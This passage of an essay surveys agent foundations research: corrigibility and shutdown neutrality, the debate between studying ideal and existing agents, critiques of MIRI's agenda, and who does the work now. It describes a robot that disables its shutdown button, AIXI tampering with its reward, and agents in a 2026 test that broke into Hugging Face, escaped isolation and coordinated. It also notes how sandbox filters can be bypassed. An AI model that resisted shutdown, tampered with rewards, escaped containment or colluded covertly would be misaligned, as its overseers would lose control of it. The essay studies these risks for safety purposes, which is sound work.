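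*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* gives up completeness as well as continuity. It also requires preferences about the task and preferences about shutdown to be independent of each other. The robot in the off-switch game, by contrast, satisfies all four axioms and maximises expected utility, so its design stays closest to the ideal.

An agent can also depart from the ideal in how it plans. Thorstad lists backward induction among the assumptions behind Thornley's theorem. An agent that uses backward induction works out its last choice first and then reasons back to the present, considering only what can still happen. The museum curator instead refuses the plain vase because she has already turned down the same vase with its lid.

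People disagree about whether these departures would last. Those who expect capable agents to return to the ideal can cite Wentworth and Lorell's robot, which does better on both of its aims by committing to accept offers it would otherwise refuse. They can also cite Yudkowsky's argument about obstacles.

An agent could remove one of its own safety features by self-modification even if it has no wish to lose it. Suppose a robot follows Neutrality+, Thornley's rule for ignoring the chances of different run lengths, which keeps it from giving up parcels to avoid shutdown. It expects to deliver 3 parcels if it is stopped at noon and 8 if it is stopped in the evening, a total of 11. An upgrade would raise these numbers to 5 and 10, but the upgraded robot would no longer be neutral. It would spend part of the morning disabling its shutdown button and so deliver one parcel fewer in either case.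 The total would still rise to 13, so the robot installs the upgrade. If it were offered a version that kept the neutrality, it would prefer that one, with a total of 15. But if it had to write that version itself and lost 1.5 parcels in either case by doing so, the total would be only 12. It would then install the flawed upgrade, because Neutrality+ doesn't make it give up parcels to stay neutral.

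On the other side, Petersen proved that an agent can have gaps in its preferences and still avoid every plan it considers worse than another. A commenter called DragonGod on *Normative vs Descriptive Models of Agency* goes further and suspects that generally intelligent systems in our universe don't tend to maximise expected utility. Humans are some evidence for this, because they are very capable even though their preferences change over the years and matter more in some settings than in others.

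Wentworth points out that training and evolution tend to find broad optima, which are solutions that occupy a large region of the search space, so that small changes don't ruin them. They may never find a slightly better solution that needs exact tuning. This tendency could favour either side. Wentworth thinks it probably favours goal-directed systems, but acknowledges that the arguments are informal. Even if it does, the systems' goals might not satisfy all four axioms, since preferences with gaps might occupy more of the space than preferences without them.

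The experiments provide little evidence on this question. Cullen and colleagues' networks were neutral only when the reward encouraged neutrality, so further training that rewarded only coins would probably gradually remove it. This is weak evidence about training that makes a system more capable without rewarding it for running longer. Mazeika and colleagues' work on language models is also inconclusive, because the questions they asked couldn't reveal gaps. Training will probably restore whatever it rewards, but it is much less clear that general competence will restore the rest.

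### Where to begin

Even if each aim depends on the others, researchers have to start somewhere, and Wentworth would start with existing agents. In his 2021 research plan, he argued that MIRI had mostly been asking how to build an AI with certain good properties, and had treated agency in general as secondary. His example was the problem of agents that build copies or successors. He saw this as a basic model of evolution, which researchers could extend with small mutations and check against real organisms. MIRI had instead framed the problem as proof systems proving things about other proof systems, an approach he thought nobody would choose for studying bacteria.

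Garrabrant, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, disagreed. He said that MIRI had been studying agency in general all along, and that it used agents built from proofs because those were the ones it could establish anything about. Researchers who wanted one particular kind of AI, he argued, would have rejected such agents because they looked so unlike real ones. He added that almost the entire team had changed twice and each group had still ended up working on the same thing, which suggested to him that agency in general is a natural topic. He also doubted that the line between prescriptive and descriptive work makes sense, since one could define agency as the route from the prescriptive to the descriptive.

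Wentworth answered that someone who starts from ideals will overlook important things. Broad optima are one example, because a narrow optimum is just as good by the standards of an ideal. The Kelly criterion is another. Demski has argued that it isn't a principle of ideal choice, but Wentworth thinks it describes agents in suitable environments very well. Above all, a prescriptive researcher can easily skip questions such as what a goal is, although many principles of ideal choice make no sense without answers to them. Wentworth had seen no sign that starting from description would miss any key principle.

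Garrabrant answered that he and Wentworth might differ over reflection, meaning an agent's reasoning about itself. He suggested that Wentworth was perhaps studying agents in general, while MIRI studied the narrower class of agents that reflect. Wentworth accepted this and said he would have followed a path much like MIRI's if he had expected reflection to be the main obstacle, but he expected it to become easier once the rest of the theory was in place. Garrabrant agreed that we can probably understand a bacterium's agency without fully understanding a human's, but not the other way round.

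This exchange supports Wentworth on what to study first, but not his claim that starting with description misses nothing. In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?*, he classed the problem of trusting a successor as only loosely relevant to existing agents. A bacterium never has to judge whether its offspring will have the right goal, because it just divides and natural selection removes the failures. An AI system that builds one very powerful successor may not get a second attempt, so it needs grounds for trusting that successor before building it. Someone who studied only bacteria would have no reason to ask what those grounds might be.

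The same post called both kinds of work necessary for the best outcomes with AI. We need an account of existing agents to locate values in human beings, and a theory of design to keep an AI system aimed at those values while it copies and modifies itself. A design can't preserve a goal that nobody has specified, which favours starting with description when the values are still unspecified.

Another objection to starting with description is that the task may be too large. Rice and Manheim think predicting an arbitrary agent is much harder than building one we understand, which MacDermott disputed with his comparison to chess. Wentworth, whom Rice and Manheim quote in an appendix, seems to want something like MacDermott's summary of how a program plays. He compares his goal to statistical mechanics, which lets physicists predict the pressure of a gas without following every molecule. Statistical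 mechanics adds nothing to quantum mechanics in principle, but in practice physicists could predict little of interest without it.

Even if the tasks differ, designers can't avoid the general one altogether. To prove that the robot and its helpers will stop, the engineers have to find one robot x such that every helper h it might build also stops:

∃x ∀h (if x builds h, then h stops when the operator presses x's button)

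The first symbol requires a single design, as in Rice and Manheim's easier task. The second again requires a claim about every member of a class. The engineers can shrink the class by letting the robot build only three approved kinds of trolley, and then the proof needs very little theory. The proof needs far more theory if the robot may write any software.

By the time of their exchange, Wentworth and Garrabrant had both turned to a problem that comes before either starting point, which is how things like trees, trolleys and agents stand out from the atoms that make them up. They wanted a theory of abstraction to explain this. Wentworth hoped the theory would let researchers measure whether a trained network has the concept of a tree, much as a thermometer measures temperature, and show the right way to pick out one part of a larger system. Engineers might be able to use it to work out where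 the robot ends and its helpers begin, but it would not settle whether the robot should cooperate with its copy.

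## Does this research help to align the AI systems being built?

The leading AI companies train large neural networks to predict human text, then reward them for giving good answers and completing tasks. They don't build these networks from a theory of agency, so anyone who proves theorems about agents to make AI safer has to explain how the theorems will affect the networks. Each aim has its own explanation, and some are more developed than others.

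### Three routes to safer systems

The original hope behind the theory of ideal agents was to build an aligned system from parts that people understand. In 2006 Yudkowsky wrote that creating general AI would take enough mastery of rationality to "build a complete working rationalist out of toothpicks and rubber bands". Rice and Manheim quote him, along with Demski's more recent expectation that people will at some point be able to build agents from the ground up. Nobody has built a capable system this way, and in 2023 MacDermott remarked that hopes of building an aligned system by hand had faded.

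A more modest hope is that theory will clarify the concepts engineers use, which MIRI calls deconfusion. Yudkowsky has compared aligning AI without it to sending a rocket to the Moon before anyone has invented calculus. This approach has had some success. In 2026, when Cullen and colleagues trained networks to be neutral about shutdown, they were working on a problem that Soares and colleagues had stated in 2015. Other concepts, such as logical counterfactuals, still have no accepted theory.

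People who study existing agents hope to read goals and world-models out of trained systems, so that engineers can find out what a system is trying to do before they release it. The work on world-models has got further than the work on goals, but it isn't ready for a large model. Richens and Everitt's method assumes an observer who can ask unlimited questions and learn the exact probability of each action. A real system gives one action at a time, so the observer has to estimate those probabilities from many actions. An observer might need about 2,400 prescriptions to estimate, to within 2 percentage points, how often a doctor prescribes treatment A, and that covers only one setting of the experiment. Levine lists the total number of experiments needed as an open problem.

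The extracted model might also use concepts that people don't have. Levine points to a theorem by Wentworth and Lorell about "natural latents". It gives conditions under which the hidden variables of two models that make the same predictions must be translatable into each other. If a network's concepts met these conditions, engineers could find its counterpart of "parcel" or "person". The theorem doesn't show that any particular network meets them.

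Designers of safe agents want to give companies a design they can copy or a guarantee they can rely on. So far they have proofs about simple machines and idealised agents, and training methods that partly work on small models. An engineer could use the proof about the robot's brakes today, but nobody has a comparable proof for a language model that can browse the internet and run code.

### Why theory might have to come first

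Soares and Fallenstein base their argument on chess, where Shannon's ideal search gave programmers an exact statement of the problem their shortcuts were meant to solve. AI companies now have a similarly precise goal for part of their work. When they train a language model to predict text, Levine explains, they reduce its average surprise at human writing. But nobody has stated exactly what it means for a model to do what people intend, so nobody can work out how close a training method comes to achieving it.

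Programmers can fix a chess program after it loses a game, but Altair argues in *My research agenda in agent foundations* that people may get only one chance to build a safe AI. In *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science* (Altair, 2025), he explains that the powerful agents he worries about don't exist yet. He expects them to be deadly by default, so the danger of building one as an experiment would outweigh what people learned from it. He doesn't think experiments on current models would help him either, because these models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand.

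Altair thinks we already have the information we need. In most sciences, people observe something and look for the laws behind it. With AI, we know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of computation and the rules by which networks learn, and we have to work out what follows from them. He compares this to Alan Turing's 1936 work, which laid out what computers could and couldn't do before anyone had built a modern one. He also notes that physicists got nuclear reactions mostly right on the first try.

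Wentworth instead compares the problem to getting from castles to skyscrapers, which took advances in materials and structural engineering rather than making stone towers a little taller each time. He accepts that turning a theory into something that works is hard, but expects it to get much easier after the first few successes.

In a long comment under Altair's 2025 post, a reader who doesn't work on AI safety disputes most of this. The commenter says people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the much larger amount that didn't, and adds that computation may have been unusually easy to formalise. The commenter also argues that researchers already have agents to study, since humans are intelligent and partly agentic, and current models are cheap to test. If a theory doesn't apply to either, the commenter asks why it would apply to the first dangerous system.

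Another commenter replied with a list of ideas that began as pure thought, including Einstein's account of simultaneity and Schrödinger's prediction that hereditary material would be an aperiodic crystal. The critic answered that scientists then tested these ideas against observations and threw out the ones that failed.

A theory of agents should apply to the agents we have, as the critic says, but this objection applies more to Altair's way of working than to the whole field. Richens and colleagues extracted world-models from agents they had trained, and Everitt and colleagues measured how fully language models used their capabilities to pursue a given goal. Altair's argument is stronger as an explanation of why experiments won't be enough. An agent that behaves well because it is weak, or because it knows that people are watching, may behave differently once it is powerful and unobserved.

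### One chance in ten

The most detailed sceptical assessment is Daniel Dewey's *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), which examined the largest part of the 2014 agenda. Dewey led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had supported MIRI. Staff there had spent over 100 hours trying to write a more detailed case for the research, but ended up with the simple argument that if people don't understand how an AI system should reason, they will make many mistakes in designing it, and even a small mistake could be catastrophic.

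Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory, and that some mistakes would be catastrophic. But he thought the research had only about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI, even if it matured and there was little other alignment research. He lowered this to about 10% once he allowed for other research. He also put the chance that the theory would apply to advanced AI at roughly 25%, and the chance that other research was more promising at roughly 75%.

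His main reason was that he could find no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system. Two accomplished researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI claimed. Engineers would also have to approximate the theory to use it, and the approximation might lose the properties that made the theory attractive.

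He also gave weight to the opinions of other experts. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors, a graduate student and its own technical advisers to assess five of MIRI's papers. Some reviewers found some of the work new and impressive, but overall the reviews suggested that it had little potential to reduce risks from AI. Dewey admitted that experts can overlook good work. For example, he thought MIRI's decision theory was an important step forward in philosophy, though few philosophers had taken it up. But in that case, he knew of philosophers who had studied the work closely and thought well of it.

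Dewey preferred an approach based on Paul Christiano's ideas, which trains a system to reason in ways that humans demonstrate or approve of. Christiano argued that such a system doesn't need a perfect model of what people want, because even with a vague one it can predict that they wouldn't approve of being killed or manipulated. He also argued that if the system starts anywhere near the right answer, it will ask people what to do, and their replies will bring it closer. Dewey thought that if this approach did need a deeper theory, failures in weaker systems would probably make that clear in time, though he accepted that some failures might appear only in very capable systems.

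Soares replied in the comments that he didn't expect an advanced AI system to be free of bugs or proven safe, and that he thought the most likely result of a serious design flaw was a system that didn't work. He worried about small early choices that are hard to reverse. In the 1970s, the designers of the programming language C decided to mark the end of a piece of text with a zero instead of storing its length at the start. A program that misses the zero can continue into neighbouring memory, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. An AI developer might similarly discover that a system was misaligned and have no time to rebuild it.

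Soares also thought AIXI was a poor test of whether theory is useful, because it combined ideas the field already had. He preferred the examples of Bayes, Turing and Shannon, whose theories engineers use all the time. Another commenter suspected that Christiano's approach looked better only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano answered that most of its problems would arise for MIRI too. Logical inductors, for instance, can be unreliable in much the same way as trained networks.

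Dewey's doubt about applicability has held up well. The most capable systems of 2026 are still trained neural networks, and nobody designs them by approximating AIXI or logical induction. His preferred alternative hasn't had a fair test, though, because companies don't train models on human approval alone. They also reward models for correct answers in mathematics and programming, regardless of how the models reach them. Dewey distinguished his proposal from such methods, which let a system develop its own way of making decisions.

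Dewey still wanted enough of the research to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, because few other funders or researchers would take it up if MIRI stopped. He thought MIRI was about the right size for this.

### Is there a precise theory to find?

Some disagreements about the research arise because its supporters want different things from it. Rice and Manheim separate four arguments:

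- *Incidental utility*: the research teaches us something useful about safety, whether or not it deserves priority. Wei Dai has argued that decision theory helps people understand how a flawed decision procedure could make an AI system fail. But the same knowledge might help people build more capable systems sooner, and Dai has given this as a reason why he stopped working on decision theory.
- *Deconfusion*: alignment is hopeless until we understand agency better, even if we never get an exact theory. Soares and Demski have both argued along these lines. Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, objects that work on machine learning also clears up concepts.
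- *Precise specification*: researchers can find a theory exact enough to build an agent from. Critics doubt that such a theory exists, or that anyone could apply it to a real system.
- *Prediction*: researchers can find a theory exact enough to predict roughly what any agent will do. Wentworth is working towards this, and the objections are the same.

The case for giving this research top priority depends on ordinary machine-learning safety work being unlikely to succeed. Someone who thinks that work has a 75% chance of being enough can therefore give the case at most a 25% chance of being right, however good the theory is. This limit doesn't apply to the view that the research has incidental utility, because that view doesn't require the research to be a priority.

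The doubt about whether an exact theory exists affects the last two arguments. Rohin Shah expects MIRI's theories to be too imprecise to build on. A loose theory of good reasoning might tell us something about what a network will learn. But to improve the network's training, we would need further conclusions based on that one, and the errors add up. If each of four steps had an 80% chance of being right, and the steps were independent, the whole argument would have only a 41% chance.

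Ngo gave the best-known version of this doubt in his 2018 essay *Realism about rationality*. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum in a short equation and prove things about it. Fitness is just as important in biology, but nobody can write a simple formula for it, because it depends on almost everything about an organism and its surroundings. Ngo suspected that intelligence was more like fitness, and said this suspicion was closely tied to his scepticism about agent foundations.

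The opposite case appears in the discussion of *What just happened* (2026), a retrospective on alignment research apparently written by Ngo. One reader argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for theories like those of physics, which would have to simplify it drastically. The author replied by asking whether anyone before Newton would have expected a physical law as simple as F = ma, or anyone before Darwin a theory of life as simple as evolution. A subject we don't understand looks messy whether or not it has a simple theory, so its messiness is weak evidence that it has none. He admits that some fields have stayed messy. Another reader, credited with the main result in the paper on FairBot, called agent foundations "an extremely fun field" but saw little connection with the AI systems that companies are building.

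The results so far suggest that the answer depends on the topic. Researchers have proved exact bounds on how accurate a capable agent's world-model must be, and these hold even for agents that make mistakes. They have no comparable result for goals, and Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that choosing the simplest explanation of an agent's behavior isn't enough to identify its goals. Some parts of rationality may have precise theories even if no single precise theory covers all of it.

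### Who does the work now

MIRI made agent foundations its main research focus in 2013. It announced in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that its top priority was now to influence public opinion and policy. It had become more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time.

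MIRI's agent foundations team, which included Garrabrant, left at the end of June 2024. MIRI explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set up the team, no longer expected this kind of work to produce significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders had considered giving the team a new focus, or hosting it as an independent group with its own funding, but decided it was best to part ways. Demski (2024), who had by then been out of a job for over a month, wrote more bluntly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had "eliminated" the team.

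A commenter on MIRI's announcement found the decision to stop supporting agent foundations odd, because the point of a pause in AI development is to use the time for something, and this research seemed a good candidate. A member of MIRI's staff replied that the leaders didn't have enough hope in agent foundations to keep supporting it, though he still thought the research did more good than harm. MIRI's decision is strong evidence that the people who started the programme thought it was too slow. It is weaker evidence that the theory is wrong, because they had also lost confidence in technical solutions to alignment more generally.

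The work has since spread across small groups, universities and companies. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) gives rough staff estimates, measured in full-time workers, for most kinds of safety research. Its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry, and some people are counted in several entries.

| Line of work | Estimated full-time staff |
|---|---|
| Agent foundations | No estimate, but eight people named |
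| Trusting successors | 1–10 |
| Natural abstractions | 1–10 |
| Kosoy's programme, including infra-Bayesianism | 3 |
| Corrigibility (two entries) | 1–10 each |
| Proofs that safety methods work given enough resources | 5–10 |
| Scientist AI | 1–10 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | 10–100 |
| Adjusting models by their outputs, mostly at AI companies | Over 500 |

Design seems to attract the most people, because guaranteed safe AI has the highest estimated headcount of the theoretical programmes. Some of the research on existing agents takes place at Google DeepMind, which builds advanced AI systems. Arb Research lists the Causal Incentives Working Group among the company's safety teams, and Everitt, Richens and Kenton among its safety researchers. Their results have a more direct route to current models than MIRI's did, though Arb Research doesn't report whether the company uses the results when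 it decides what to release.

The people Arb Research lists under agent foundations, including Demski, Altair and Sam Eisenstat, hope to find out what is impossible and what any aligned system must have. Eventually they hope to use this to design systems that stay safe when they reason about and change themselves. The work has also had setbacks. Harms proposed corrigibility as an agent's only goal in 2024, and has since published a post called *Serious Flaws in CAST*. CAST is his abbreviation for the proposal.

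### Two cases from 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. The investigators relied on transcripts of the agents' reasoning, which was in readable text. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded in its August 2026 report that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scoring program worked, not to steal the answers.

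Research on existing agents could have checked this conclusion without relying on what the agents wrote. Suppose agents can open either the scoring code or the answers, and they open the scoring code in 80 out of 100 such choices. On MacDermott and colleagues' measure, the goal of reading the scoring code then gets 0.19 per choice, the same as for the mouse that usually walks towards the cheese. The goal of reading the answers gets −0.19 if we use a minus sign for behaviour that works against a goal. This would support METR's interpretation, but an agent might also study the scoring code to get the answers.

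Kenton and colleagues' causal test is designed to distinguish an agent's ends from its means. Researchers could rerun the same agents in a sealed copy of the network and make the scoring code useless for finding the answers. Agents that wanted only the answers should then ignore the code, while agents that wanted to understand the scoring should still read it. Researchers can repeat a trained model's run hundreds of times with only one detail changed. However, the agents might notice that the network was a copy and behave differently, and the researchers would still have to guess which goals to test.

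Such methods will matter more if transcripts become less informative. Levine notes that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. He also reports that another AI agent gave the agents the goal of hacking the site. To prevent a similar attack, engineers would need to know whether the agents had made the goal their own or would have dropped it if the first agent had stopped. The transcripts may suggest an answer, but engineers could test this directly by repeating the run and changing the first agent's instructions partway through.

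OpenAI could have anticipated the motive from the theory of ideal agents. AIXI tampers with its reward whenever it has learned that tampering increases the reward, so an agent scored by a program has a reason to tamper with that program. But the theory doesn't predict when this will happen or how likely it is, and the same warning applies to almost every agent trained with rewards. The theory of cooperation between programs also suggests that future coordination could be harder to detect. The agents in July coordinated by sending messages, which investigators could read afterwards, but Levine warns that agents that can read one another's code may work together against the people they serve in ways that people can't detect.

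In September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The tests found the problem before the release, but such tests are less useful for showing that a model is safe. If a model stays within its scope in 3,000 independent test runs, we can be about 95% confident that it strays less than once in 1,000 similar runs. With a million runs a day, it could still stray almost a thousand times daily, and more often if users gave it tasks unlike those in the tests.

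A guarantee would have to cover untested tasks, and it would be hard to get one from the existing designs. Thornley's training method affects an agent's attitude to being stopped, but not which files it opens. A quantilizer could start from what human programmers do with the same permissions, but a long programming task involves hundreds of choices, far too many for the quantilizer's guarantee to be of much use.

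A filter like the one Dalrymple and colleagues propose is more practical. Engineers could list the files, servers and commands that a task requires, and have a small program block everything else. They could prove that the program enforces the list, but the proof would assume that the model could not bypass the program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents in the July test, but they found ways to exchange messages and reach another company's systems. The list is easy to write when a model only needs to edit one folder, but hard when the job is open-ended. A model told to "find out why the website is slow", for example, may have good reasons to look almost anywhere.
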